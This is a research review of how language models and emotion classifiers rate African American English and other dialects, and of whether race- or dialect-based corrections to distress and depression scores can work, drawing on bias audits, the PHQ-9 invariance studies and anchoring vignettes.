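The comparison uses Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the SAE and AAE ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated each tweet alone, SAE tweets scored higher on the positive traits and lower on the negative ones, mostly by small to medium amounts. The effect was among the largest for articulation, at 0.59 to 0.69 depending on the model, and close to zero for determination.

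When a model rated the two tweets side by side, the differences generally grew. DeepSeek's average effect rose by about 52%. The pattern is not universal, since some other versions of Llama showed smaller side-by-side effects than the main version.

Having a model rate two tweets together may itself cause part of the difference in its ratings, because tweets with the same meaning differ in little except dialect. Comparisons can also reveal small differences that are harder to see when each item is scored separately. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a study of models that answer spoken questions, used a judge model to compare answers given to speakers with different accents. In head-to-head comparisons, answers to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time. But when the judge picked the best and worst from groups of answers, no accent differed significantly from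 mainstream American English.

The relevant setting depends on the service. A chatbot usually reads one person's messages, while a triage system that ranks a queue compares people with each other. Even in a queue, the messages would differ in content, so the model would have more to go on besides dialect than it had in this test.

An average can also hide what happens to individuals. If a model rates one AAE tweet two points higher than its SAE twin and another two points lower, the average difference is zero, but it has treated both writers differently. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of the differences while ignoring their direction:

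gap = (1/N) Σ | SAE score *i* − AAE score *i* |

The gaps in ratings are scaled so that traits can be compared. For tweets rated alone, Llama had the largest gaps, including 0.27 for incoherence and 0.23 for rudeness. Most gaps for the other two models were between 0.08 and 0.17. Prejudice doesn't account for all of this, because almost any rewording can change a rating. But a wrong score affects the writer in much the same way whether or not the errors consistently go in one direction.

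Evidence on the strongest current models is limited. Matched guise probing needs word probabilities, which companies often restrict. For GPT-4, OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely next words, so Hofmann and colleagues had to skip some analyses. Tests of commercial models therefore tend to ask for ratings or choices, and they often use the cheaper models.

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested Claude Haiku, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini on 15 sentence pairs. When asked to choose between two jobs for each speaker, Claude Haiku made 14 of the AAE speakers janitors and one a software engineer, while it split the SAE speakers eight to seven. Fifteen pairs are too few to give precise rates, but the 14-to-one split is hard to dismiss. When asked to name the speakers, Claude Haiku gave AAE speakers names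 such as Deshawn and Jamal, which it never gave SAE speakers. So a model that has to supply details about a writer may link dialect to race, even though GPT-5.2 rarely did so when it could answer "unknown".

### Naming the dialect

Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans much more favorably when the prompt named them. GPT-4's top five adjectives in that case were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the ratings worse. The tests differ in what they name and in what else the model sees, so the results may not conflict.

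In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) showed ten models either two passages, one in a regional dialect and one in standard German, or just two labels, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect".

| Study | Model sees, without naming | Model sees, with naming | Effect of naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | AAE or SAE tweet | "Black" or "White", no tweet | Much more favourable adjectives |
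| Kondapally and colleagues | AAE and SAE tweets | The same tweets, with the dialect named | More bias in two of three models side by side, less in two of three when rated alone |
| Bui and colleagues | Dialect and standard German passages | Names of the dialects, no passages | Usually more bias |

Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the other two studies named a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models from disparaging Black people, but probably much less on what models say about speakers of "AAVE", the label in Kondapally's prompts, or of Alemannic. The German result supports this reading, because naming a dialect can increase bias even when the model has no text to react to. But the three studies also used different models and scoring methods, and none compared a race label with a dialect label on the same text.

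Kondapally and colleagues overstate their findings when they say in their discussion that naming the dialect increased bias across all models and traits. Their results for tweets rated alone contradict this.

Still, the finding is a warning for anyone who wants to add a dialect detector to a support service. If the detector passes the label "AAE" to a language model along with the message, the conditions are much the same as in the labelled test. A label meant to help the model read the grammar correctly could make its judgement of the writer worse.

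### Training the difference away

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from Llama. They recorded the score the model gave each SAE tweet on its own, then trained it to give the AAE version the same score. The method is called counterfactual fairness fine-tuning because the training target is the score the tweet would have received in the other dialect.

It partly worked. For tweets rated alone, bias fell on half of the 12 traits, including laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, but rose on others, including aggression and rudeness. The paper is inconsistent about intelligence and articulation, which the introduction lists among the traits that improved and the results section lists among those that got worse. For tweets rated side by side, the results section reports less bias on four traits and more on eight.

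Instructing the model to be fair reduced bias in the side-by-side test and on several traits in the other test. Sometimes this worked better than fine-tuning, but the benefit varied with the wording and from one run to the next. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations instead of its training or instructions.

Training on matched pairs also assumes the SAE version's score is correct and that both versions mean the same thing. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes one dialect the reference point, and say they chose SAE scores because the models showed less negative bias in them. This could cause a new error in reading distress. If someone translates "I BIN tired" as "I've been tired", the translation loses information about how long the tiredness has lasted. A model trained to score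 both sentences alike would learn to ignore that information in the original too.

### Race, class and prestige

Unlike SAE, AAE has low prestige in institutions, and people associate it with Black speakers. Either difference could cause a harsh rating, and studies of other dialects can help separate the two effects.

German regional dialects are a good comparison because, unlike AAE, they aren't stereotypically associated with a particular race. Bui and colleagues took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Each model then had to assign adjectives to one of two writers. Scores ran from −1 to 1, where 1 means every adjective went to the writer it stereotypically describes and 0 means no pattern.

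GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer all the "uneducated" words and the standard writer all the "educated" ones, for a score of 1.0 on education. The researchers also had models make decisions, such as which writer should apply for farm work and which for psychiatry. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on these, meaning more than 95% of its choices followed the stereotype. Overall, the ten models also tended to judge dialect writers as careless, closed-minded, rural and temperamental.

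These scores look far more extreme than the AAE results, but they show only that the preference is consistent, not how strong it is. The tests forced the models to choose, so a model with a very slight preference could score 1.0 by making the same choice every time.

Two of Hofmann's findings also held in German. On most traits, dialect text evoked more bias than standard text with random errors. In the decision test with real passages, larger and smaller models from the same family differed significantly in 22 cases, and the larger model was more biased in all of them. So neither pattern requires a racialised dialect. Models seem to perceive speakers of low-prestige dialects in general as less educated, which probably accounts for part of the bias against AAE. That would fit Törnberg's finding that models assume AAE speakers are less educated.

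Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared dialects all associated with Black speakers. They put 260 statements into SAE, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. Pidgin is an everyday language that many people dismiss as broken English, while Nigerian Standard English is the prestigious variety used in schools and offices. Ten open models then predicted adjectives describing the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

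Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after AAE than after SAE and 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin, but about 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English. If race alone explained the increases, both Nigerian varieties should have shown one, so prestige appears to matter. However, written Nigerian Standard English is close to SAE, and the study doesn't show that the models recognised it as Nigerian. If they didn't, its result isn't evidence of how models treat educated Nigerians.

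AAE and Pidgin evoked different stereotypes. For tenants, the negative words whose probability rose most were "unstable", "shady" and "irresponsible" after AAE, and "corrupt" and "lazy" after Pidgin. For neighbours, "shady" rose most after AAE, while "foreign" rose most after Pidgin, more than doubling in probability. A general dislike of non-standard English can't explain the difference, because the two dialects have similarly low prestige. The stereotypes match familiar prejudices about Black Americans and Nigerians respectively.

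The size of these effects calls for some caution. When the researchers replaced the dialect statements with trivial ones, such as liking red or liking blue, the probabilities still moved, and the dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large. After Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more probable for roommates, so part of the measured shift isn't a stereotype. Positive adjectives became slightly more probable after Pidgin but less probable after AAE, so the evidence of a penalty is clearer for AAE. A language model generated the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

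The studies suggest that models judge AAE writers negatively both for using a low-prestige dialect and because of specifically racial stereotypes. The label "uneducated" mostly reflects the dialect's low prestige. "Aggressive" and "shady" seem to reflect racial stereotypes more, but models also judged German dialect writers to be temperamental, so they may associate quick tempers with non-standard speech more widely. We can't tell from these studies how much each bias contributes for a given message.

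### From traits to distress

Many of these traits are similar to the signs a model uses to judge distress. Aggression and rudeness resemble anger, incoherence can look like confused thinking, and laziness can look like exhaustion. A model that associates AAE with these traits could therefore misread an AAE writer's emotional state, even if it never infers the writer's group.

In the invented message, "I don't tell nobody nothing no more" describes withdrawal. A model that associates the grammar with aggression might read the sentence as hostile. If it also classifies the message as incoherent, it might give less weight to the tight chest and the sleepless nights. It could then rate the distress 4 in the first step when it should have rated it 5. Removing the guess about the writer's group and the two-point correction would not fix that error.

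This is an inference, because none of these studies had a model rate distress. Prejudice on one question doesn't always carry over to another. In the small test where Claude Haiku assigned almost every AAE speaker the job of janitor, it also rated how likely each speaker was to get into trouble, and it answered "unlikely" for nearly everyone in both dialects. It's also uncertain which direction any error would go. Assuming a writer is "unstable" might raise a model's distress score, while assuming they are "aggressive" might lower it by making fear or sadness look like anger.

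Matched pairs could settle the question if researchers asked models for a distress score instead of a list of traits. Anger is the easiest part of distress to check because emotion recognition software reports it directly. Dorn and colleagues examined how such software handles AAE, drawing partly on personal experiences of being misclassified as aggressive.

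## How distress is misread in dialect before any correction

Dorn and colleagues tested how well seven emotion models read AAE, using tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They dropped very short tweets and those with links, then scored the remaining 2.7 million for dialect density. Annotators then labelled a sample of 875, about half of it dense in AAE features.

Annotators who don't know a dialect may mislabel the emotions expressed in it. For the AAE-dense tweets, the researchers therefore treated only the labels of three African American annotators who speak AAE as correct. For the other tweets, called SAE tweets here, they used labels from the whole team of 12, including nine people who don't speak AAE. Annotators rated each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong.

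Three of the models (a word list and two small open language models) agreed with people so poorly across all the tweets that their errors are weak evidence about dialect. The error rates below are for the other four models.

### False anger and missed sadness

Among tweets labeled as having no anger, SpanEmo, a classifier that social scientists often use, reported anger in 25% of those in SAE and 60% of those in AAE. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake much less often, about 12% of the time overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on AAE as on SAE. That implies roughly 7% on SAE tweets and 20% on AAE tweets.

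The table shows each error rate on AAE tweets divided by the rate on SAE tweets. Latimer is a version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on texts from a wider range of communities.

| Model | Reporting anger that is absent | Missing joy | Missing sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Latimer | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| SpanEmo | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

The fourth model, another classifier, matched SpanEmo on anger and the two GPT models on sadness.

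Ratios can exaggerate rare errors. GPT-4o-mini missed only about 9% of joyful tweets overall, so even four times its SAE rate is not very high. The ratio for sad tweets is smaller, but the model missed between 54% and 69% of them overall, depending on the prompt. A service that looks for distress should worry more about a modest increase in missed sadness than about a fourfold increase in missed joy.

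None of this shows up in the models' average scores, so an auditor who looked only at those would conclude that dialect made no difference. Across all emotions, GPT-4o-mini's recall was 0.69 on AAE tweets and 0.70 on the full sample, and its precision was slightly higher on AAE.

### How far to trust the answer key

Different annotators labelled the two halves of the sample, which affects the anger and sadness results differently. The annotators who spoke AAE generally saw more emotion than the others did, whatever the dialect of the text. When the labels include more anger, a model has fewer chances to report anger wrongly, so this should have made the anger gap smaller. The gap appeared anyway, which makes it more convincing. But when the labels include more faint sadness, a model can miss more of it, so the choice of annotators may have inflated the sadness gap.

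The sadness labels are also the least certain. One annotator saw strong sadness and another saw none in 26 of the AAE tweets, but in only four SAE tweets. The researchers counted such tweets as sad, so a model that found no sadness in them was counted as missing it. The AAE-speaking annotators agreed much more on anger. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for anger, compared with 0.32 for all annotators and emotions together.

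With only three AAE speakers, one person's habits can greatly affect the results, and a single annotator labelled about a quarter of the AAE tweets alone. SpanEmo's figures also depend on the low score, just 0.05, at which the researchers counted an emotion as present. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false positives in both dialects.

Fear was too rare in the sample to compare across dialects. This is a serious gap for judging distress, because a message about sleepless nights and a tight chest probably expresses anxiety more than anger. The tweets are also more than a decade old, and the models are much less advanced than those in use in late 2026.

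### Swearing and grammar

Dorn and colleagues used regressions to estimate how strongly each AAE feature predicted the labels that models and people gave. Two of the features involve profanity, the n-word and "-ass" in phrases such as "some random-ass bar". These two had the strongest association with the models' labels (0.24 for "-ass" and 0.20 for the n-word) and a weaker one with the AAE speakers' labels (0.17 for both). For the annotators who don't speak AAE, the n-word was the strongest predictor, at 0.29.

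The researchers suggest that outsiders and models misread a style the linguist Arthur Spears calls augmentation, in which speakers add words to make a phrase more entertaining. "Get out of bed" might become "Get your lazy behind out of bed", which someone who doesn't know the style may take as hostile.

Swearing can't be the whole explanation, because the missing "-s" in "she sing", which isn't rude, predicted the models' labels almost as strongly (0.19). The strongest predictor of the AAE speakers' labels was also grammatical. It was the "done" that marks an action as completed, as in "she done left already". AAE speakers tended to see less sadness in tweets with this "done", while the other annotators did not. Perhaps the construction has a tone that outsiders don't hear, although a few unusual tweets could also produce this result. All the features together explained at most 27% of the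 variation in any of these models' anger labels.

The invented message contains no swearing, the most likely trigger for a false reading of anger. This study compared different tweets, not the same content in two dialects, so subject and tone may have varied along with the grammar. It therefore can't show how the message's grammar alone would affect the reading.

### Attempts to improve the reading

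Latimer's developers trained it on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications. Dorn and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model fairer, but the improvement is small. Latimer's false positive rate for anger was still 2.6 times as high on AAE, and it missed slightly more sadness overall than GPT-4o-mini. Training a model on more of a community's stories may not teach it which emotions members of that community would recognise in a tweet.

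The researchers also tried adding three labelled examples to the prompt, with and without explanations by the AAE-speaking authors. These authors had chosen tweets that their colleagues who don't speak AAE had misunderstood. Average scores hardly changed. With the examples, GPT-4o-mini detected sadness in 46% of sad tweets, up from 31%, but more of its sadness labels were wrong.

### From tweets to neighbourhoods

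Errors like these can distort studies of whole populations. Dorn and colleagues used the full set of tweets to compare the anger that four of the models predicted in each neighbourhood with census data on race. Predicted anger rose with the share of African American residents (a typical correlation of 0.27) and fell with the share of white residents (−0.51). The full set had no reference labels for anger, so some of this pattern may be real. But models that wrongly label AAE as angry would produce a similar pattern even if everyone were equally angry.

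In *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, Mayor and Bietti counted words in about 30 million tweets and found more signs of depression in US counties with larger ethnic minority populations. Because those signs were word counts, part of the difference could come from how people write, unless the words mean the same thing in every community.

### Posts that reveal little about depression

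The labels other people give tweets may not match how the writer felt. Depression researchers can instead compare people's writing with the symptoms they report. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) did this for 868 Facebook users in the United States, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. Participants shared their status updates and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. The study compared writers by race and didn't measure how much AAE anyone used, so its results can't be attributed to dialect.

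The researchers trained one model on White users' posts and another on Black users' posts, then tested each model on people from both groups who were not in its training data. The models used word counts, short phrases and topics to predict each person's PHQ-9 score. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Model trained on | White users | Black users |
|---|---|---|
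| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A lack of text doesn't explain the gap, since the median participant had written about 14,300 words in the White group and 12,600 in the Black group. A second pair of models, which used numerical representations of the text from BERT, an early language model, did no better. In Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*, Rai said the team reran the experiment many times because they thought they had made a mistake.

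Some well-known signs of depression appeared only among white users. Those with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I", "me" and "my" more. Black users used these words more overall, but their use didn't vary with depression. Five of the 23 negative topics that tracked depression in the whole sample, including worthlessness and not belonging, also did so only among white users. The other 18 showed no significant difference by race, so Black users' posts may contain some signs of depression that these models used badly.

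Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in ways the study didn't measure, such as other kinds of words or tone of voice. Two published letters criticised the first explanation.

In *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) asked why a model trained on Black users' posts would work better on White users (0.20) than on Black users (0.13), since models usually do best on the kind of data they learned from. This difference may not be real, because with 434 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Chance could hardly produce the difference between 0.39 and 0.13. Wang's stronger criticism is that the researchers used a small version of BERT and didn't train it for the task. A better model might have found signs that this one missed.

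In the other letter, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argued that the researchers had relied on Facebook posts, which are public, and that many people avoid disclosing mental illness in public. Black people may have more reason to be careful, because depression can be linked to experiences of racism. De Freitas expected better evidence from private settings, such as text messages and therapy, and from newer models trained on a wider range of writing. He also warned against treating Black Americans as a uniform group.

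I find no obvious conflict here with the paper's own caveats, since

Rai and colleagues asked whether the results would hold outside social media. In an interview for the Chicago Crusader article *Language of Depression Among Black Americans is Not the Same*, Rai limited the first explanation to social media, saying that depression may not show in the language Black participants use there.

Research on text messages gives De Freitas some support. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* cites one study in which people's text messages were more useful than their tweets for detecting depression. In another, people with more depressive symptoms used more first-person pronouns and negative words, but only in messages to close contacts. Neither result is broken down by race. The Facebook finding still needs a proper replication. A later study of personal narratives,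 *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive*, calls it "emerging evidence".

Race and dialect are harder to separate in older work. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, found that depression classifiers trained on tweets performed differently for under-represented groups. They had no record of users' race, so they inferred it from the words in the tweets, using a classifier with 82.3% accuracy. This classifier could label a Black user who tweeted in SAE as White, so the comparison was partly between writing styles.

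### Shifted readings and uninformative ones

Whether a correction can help depends on how the original reading goes wrong. A graph can show this, with a writer's true distress along the bottom and the system's reading up the side, both from 0 to 10. If every reading were right, the points would fall on a diagonal line from corner to corner.

Now suppose the system reads the distress of everyone in a group as two points too low. The line has the same slope but sits two points below the diagonal. This is a shifted reading, and adding two points to each person's score corrects it completely.

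Suppose instead that the line is almost flat. The reading is then uninformative, because it is nearly the same for calm and desperate writers. Adding two points raises the whole line without making it steeper. The table gives invented figures for three writers.

| True distress | Shifted reading | Shifted reading + 2 | Uninformative reading | Uninformative reading + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
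| 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

The service in the earlier example calls a counsellor when its reading of a writer's distress reaches 6. With the shifted reading, the correction means that the one writer who needs a counsellor gets one. With the uninformative reading, the correction takes the service from calling a counsellor for nobody to calling one for everybody.

In this tidy example, a designer could rescue the flat line by stretching it, since the readings still rise slightly with distress. Real readings also contain a lot of scatter:

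r = a + b·d + e

Here *d* is true distress, *a* is a constant error, *b* is the slope of the line, and *e* is everything else that affects the reading, such as the topic or a swear word. A correction changes *a*. Stretching the scale increases *b*, but it increases *e* by the same factor.

Adding a constant to the readings or stretching their scale doesn't change their correlation with distress. The square of that correlation is the share of the variation in readings that a straight-line relationship with distress accounts for. In the Facebook study, that share was about 15% for White users with the model trained on White users' posts, and under 2% for Black users with either model. Adding points to every Black user's score could make the group's average exactly right, but the scores would still barely distinguish depressed Black users from other Black users. Even the 15% for White users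 is far too little for decisions about individuals.

If Black participants had all understated their symptoms on the PHQ-9 by the same amount, the correlation would not have changed. Uneven understatement could have lowered it, but Rai and colleagues cite earlier research in which the questionnaire worked similarly across racial groups, which makes this explanation less likely.

Some of the errors on tweets look more like a shift in the threshold for reporting an emotion. GPT-4o-mini missed more joy in AAE tweets than in SAE tweets, but its false positive rate for joy was 1.6 times as high on SAE tweets. A higher threshold for reporting joy in AAE would produce both differences, and lowering it would help. If the model couldn't recognise joy in AAE at all, changing the threshold would only exchange one kind of error for the other.

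The anger errors may also be partly a shift, but probably an uneven one, because they depend on what a tweet contains. If a designer subtracted the same amount from every AAE writer's anger score, the model might still label playful swearing as anger and miss real anger in messages without swearing.

### Interviews and crisis calls

More recently, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested two models in the kind of setting De Freitas recommended, using transcripts of clinical interviews. They compared speakers by race, not dialect, and used a questionnaire similar to the PHQ-9 to decide who had depression.

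The older model, Mental-RoBERTa, detected 46% of the African American participants with depression and 71% of the White ones. It detected none of the Hispanic participants with depression, but there were only three. GPT-4o-mini, given one labelled example in the prompt, instead did best for African American participants. Its balanced accuracy was 0.84 for them, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of people with depression a model detects and the share of people without depression it correctly identifies, so guessing scores 0.5.

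This suggests that Black speakers' words can reveal depression when the setting is private and the model is better. But only nine African American participants had depression, so detecting one more or one fewer of them changes the detection rate by 11 percentage points. The differences between groups were statistically significant, but the tests compared 20 repeated runs on largely the same people, so they show that the result is stable for these speakers but not whether it would hold for others.

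The shortage of depressed Black speakers in this collection of interviews may affect more than one study. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a review of depression screening, compares ten studies, half of which used the collection or an extended version of it. The comparison lists each study's language and accuracy, but not its participants' race or dialect.

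Junias and colleagues show how an uninformative model can look fair. They retrained Mental-RoBERTa with a penalty for unequal errors between groups. The retrained model detected at least 98% of depressed participants in every group, so the groups were almost equal on this measure. But its balanced accuracy was only about 0.57, which means it also flagged roughly 85% of the people who weren't depressed. A different penalty, focused on whichever group the model performed worst on, left larger gaps between groups but produced a more useful model.

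Some crisis detection models fail in the same way. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested models on calls in Levantine Arabic, a spoken variety that differs from standard written Arabic.

Several of the models in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* marked all or nearly all calls as at risk. They missed almost no one at risk, but only about half of the calls they flagged involved real risk, the same share a service would get by flagging every call. Other models did better, and translating the calls into English preserved much of the performance. The study didn't compare dialects, so it can't show whether Levantine speakers fare worse than speakers of other dialects.

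### Separating the language from the person

Studies that compare writers only by race or only by dialect can't separate the effects of the two. A better design varies them independently. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* did this with English and Chinese. ChatGPT-4o read a description of a friend's problems in one of the two languages, and the friend was either a native English speaker living in the United States or a native Chinese speaker living in China.

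The model's average depression rating was 68.2 for descriptions in English and 66.7 for descriptions in Chinese. Background had the opposite effect, with an average of 68.6 for the friend in China and 66.3 for the friend in the United States. If language and background had been changed together, the two effects would have largely cancelled out, and the researchers might have concluded that neither mattered.

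Language affected the model's advice much more than its reading of distress. The model rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist at 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese, while its depression ratings differed by only 1.5 points. A test of the depression ratings alone would have missed most of the difference in how the model responded.

The same design would work for the invented message. Researchers could write it in AAE and in SAE, have the writer mention being Black or White, and ask a model to rate the distress in all four versions. No published study appears to have done this.

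## How group-norm corrections are built, and whom they fail

Adding a constant can correct a shifted reading only if the constant is the right size. To choose it, a designer has to know how far a group's reports of distress typically fall below what its members feel, and whether that gap differs from other people's.

### Estimating a norm

The most direct method compares what people report with an outside measure. Harvard University's *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, gives the examples of checking claims about voting against public records and self-rated health against medical tests. If members of one group rate their health, on average, two points better than the tests suggest, that gap is the group's norm.

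Distress has no such test. An interview with a psychiatrist is perhaps the closest substitute, but psychiatrists depend heavily on what patients tell them and may have their own beliefs about how a group expresses pain.

The other method has respondents rate themselves on a scale, then rate the same few imaginary characters on that scale from short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed it for surveys in which people understand the same answer options differently. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* (Bauhoff) gives an example from research on mobility, in which one character runs 20 km twice a week and plays soccer with no problems. His mobility is the same for every respondent, so two respondents who rate him differently are probably using the scale differently.

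In an invented example, two people rate their own distress and that of two characters from 0 to 10. The mildly distressed character sleeps badly once a week, while the severely distressed one hasn't slept through the night for a month and has stopped answering the phone.

| | Mild character | Severe character | Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Person B | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Taken at face value, A is more distressed than B. But B gives low numbers to everyone. King and colleagues show that, in a simplified case without random error, a person's position relative to two vignettes is

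(self − mild) / (severe − mild).

A's self-rating is (5 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 0.4 of the way from the mild character to the severe one, and B's is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75 of the way. On A's scale, B's self-rating would be 3 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.75, so the correction adds 2.75 points to B's rating of 4.

That correction uses B's own answers, so nobody needs to know B's race. The correction becomes a group norm when researchers estimate how people like B use the scale and apply that estimate to people who never saw the vignettes. King and colleagues designed their full statistical model partly for this purpose. It uses a person's other characteristics to predict how they use the scale, so a survey can save money by giving the vignettes to only a sample of people. A system that corrects for dialect would also have to guess those characteristics.

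The method can reverse a survey's conclusion. King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party and Chinese citizens had no comparable power. Correcting the answers with the vignettes put the Mexican respondents ahead. One vignette described a man with no clean drinking water who can't vote and suffers in silence, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his.

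### What vignettes assume

King and colleagues state two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a given character's situation the same way, apart from random error.

The first assumption is hard to defend for distress. Some people would readily describe a sleepless stranger as suffering badly but say their own sleepless month was nothing much. Their vignette ratings would look ordinary, so the method would find nothing to correct. Vignettes can reveal that someone uses low numbers for everybody, but not that someone underreports only their own distress, which is the kind of underreporting that most worries people who want to correct for it.

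Dialect can make the second assumption fail. If a character says "I been tired", readers who know AAE and readers who don't may disagree about how long the tiredness has lasted, so they would rate different situations. A tight chest could also suggest anxiety to one reader and heart trouble to another.

### Whether there is a norm to apply

Researchers have often tested whether depression questionnaires work the same way for Black and White Americans. The tests look for differential item functioning, in which equally depressed people from different groups tend to answer a question differently. For example, if Black respondents were less willing to admit to feeling down, they would score lower on that question than White respondents with the same overall level of depression.

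The PHQ-9, the questionnaire in the Facebook study by Rai and colleagues, works almost the same way across the racial and ethnic groups in which it was tested. *Measurement Invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) Depression Screener* (Patel, 2017) used a national health survey of 11,738 White adults, 5,687 Black adults, and two Hispanic groups. The analysis fitted one statistical model to all the groups, then forced more and more of the model to be identical across them. If the questionnaire worked differently by race, the fit should have become clearly worse. No step changed the fit index by more than about 0.002, and the conventional threshold for a meaningful change is 0.010.

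The average scores were also nearly the same, at 3.16 out of 27 for White respondents and 3.22 for Black respondents, a difference of about 0.014 standard deviations. A slightly larger share of Black respondents scored 10 or higher, the usual cutoff for clinically significant symptoms (9.3% against 8.4%).

Harry, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the differential item functioning of PHQ-9 items*, looked at patients who already had a mental health or substance use diagnosis. They drew two random samples of 1,000 people from each of seven racial and ethnic groups. Every question showed a statistically significant difference between groups, but all the differences were too small to matter clinically. A Dutch study of 23,182 people from six ethnic groups, *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, also found that the PHQ-9 worked similarly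 across groups.

Other questionnaires look less uniform. In *Differential item functioning of the Geriatric Depression Scale‐short form*, Renn, Cross and colleagues (2026) found racial differences on four of the scale's 15 questions among volunteers at Alzheimer's research centres. Black respondents were less likely than White respondents to say they were afraid something bad would happen to them. But the racial differences formed no consistent pattern, and cognitive impairment affected answers to 12 of the questions.

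*Psychometric Limitations of the Center for Epidemiologic Studies-Depression Scale* found that, among adults with HIV, White participants more readily reported feeling sad and depressed, while Black participants more readily reported feeling disliked. A correction based on the questions about sadness would therefore go in the opposite direction from one based on the question about being disliked. Even if a designer knew a writer's race for certain, the right adjustment might depend on what the person was writing about.

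The best evidence for a real difference comes from young people. In *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Youth Depression Indicators*, Vaughn-Coaxum, Mair and Weisz analysed answers from 2,335 White, Black, Latino and Asian youths to the most widely used questionnaire on childhood depression. They found that 77% of the questions were not equivalent indicators of symptom severity across the groups. That percentage doesn't show how large the differences were or whether they would cancel out in a total score.

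These tests can't detect a group underreporting its symptoms consistently across all questions. If every Black respondent answered every question as if they were slightly less depressed than they were, the answers would still relate to one another in the usual way, and the group would appear slightly less depressed. The PHQ-9 results are therefore good evidence that particular questions don't work differently by race, but weak evidence against general underreporting.

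Still, the averages are nearly equal, so if Black Americans understate their depression more than White Americans do, they must also be more depressed, by almost exactly the extra amount they hide. This could be true, since many Black Americans face worse circumstances, but a designer would need evidence for it.

A norm from the PHQ-9 questionnaire also wouldn't necessarily apply to free text such as late-night messages, because someone may tick "nearly every day" for a symptom they would never mention unprompted. A designer would have to estimate the norm again, using messages from people whose distress had been measured separately.

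### Adding points or subtracting them

Without good measurements, a designer or a language model may fall back on popular stereotypes, which conflict. One is that Black Americans, especially the "strong Black woman", endure hardship and rarely complain. Another is that Black Americans are loud and quick to anger. A system that relied on the first stereotype would raise its reading of a Black writer's distress, while one that relied on the second might lower it, assuming that the writer's strong words don't mean much.

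With a two-point correction, the invented message's score rises from 5 to 7 under the first belief and falls to 3 under the second, so the writer gets a counsellor only under the first. If the writer had understated their distress by two points, the second correction would double the error from two points to four.

A designer would at least have to choose the direction of the correction and write it down. Language models have presumably been trained on a lot of text containing both images. In tests by Hofmann and colleagues, GPT-4's associations with AAE fit the second image, but nothing guarantees that a model would apply the same one every time.

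### The kidney equation

Medicine has used corrections by race for decades, and two of them show what can happen when a correction affects real decisions. The first was applied to estimates of how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. Measuring this directly is difficult, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. More creatinine in the blood suggests weaker kidneys.

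The first widely used equation for this estimate, introduced in 1999, included whether the patient was African American. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, the equation's developers justified this by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. If so, Black patients would average more creatinine than White patients with equally healthy kidneys, and the equation would need to allow for the difference.

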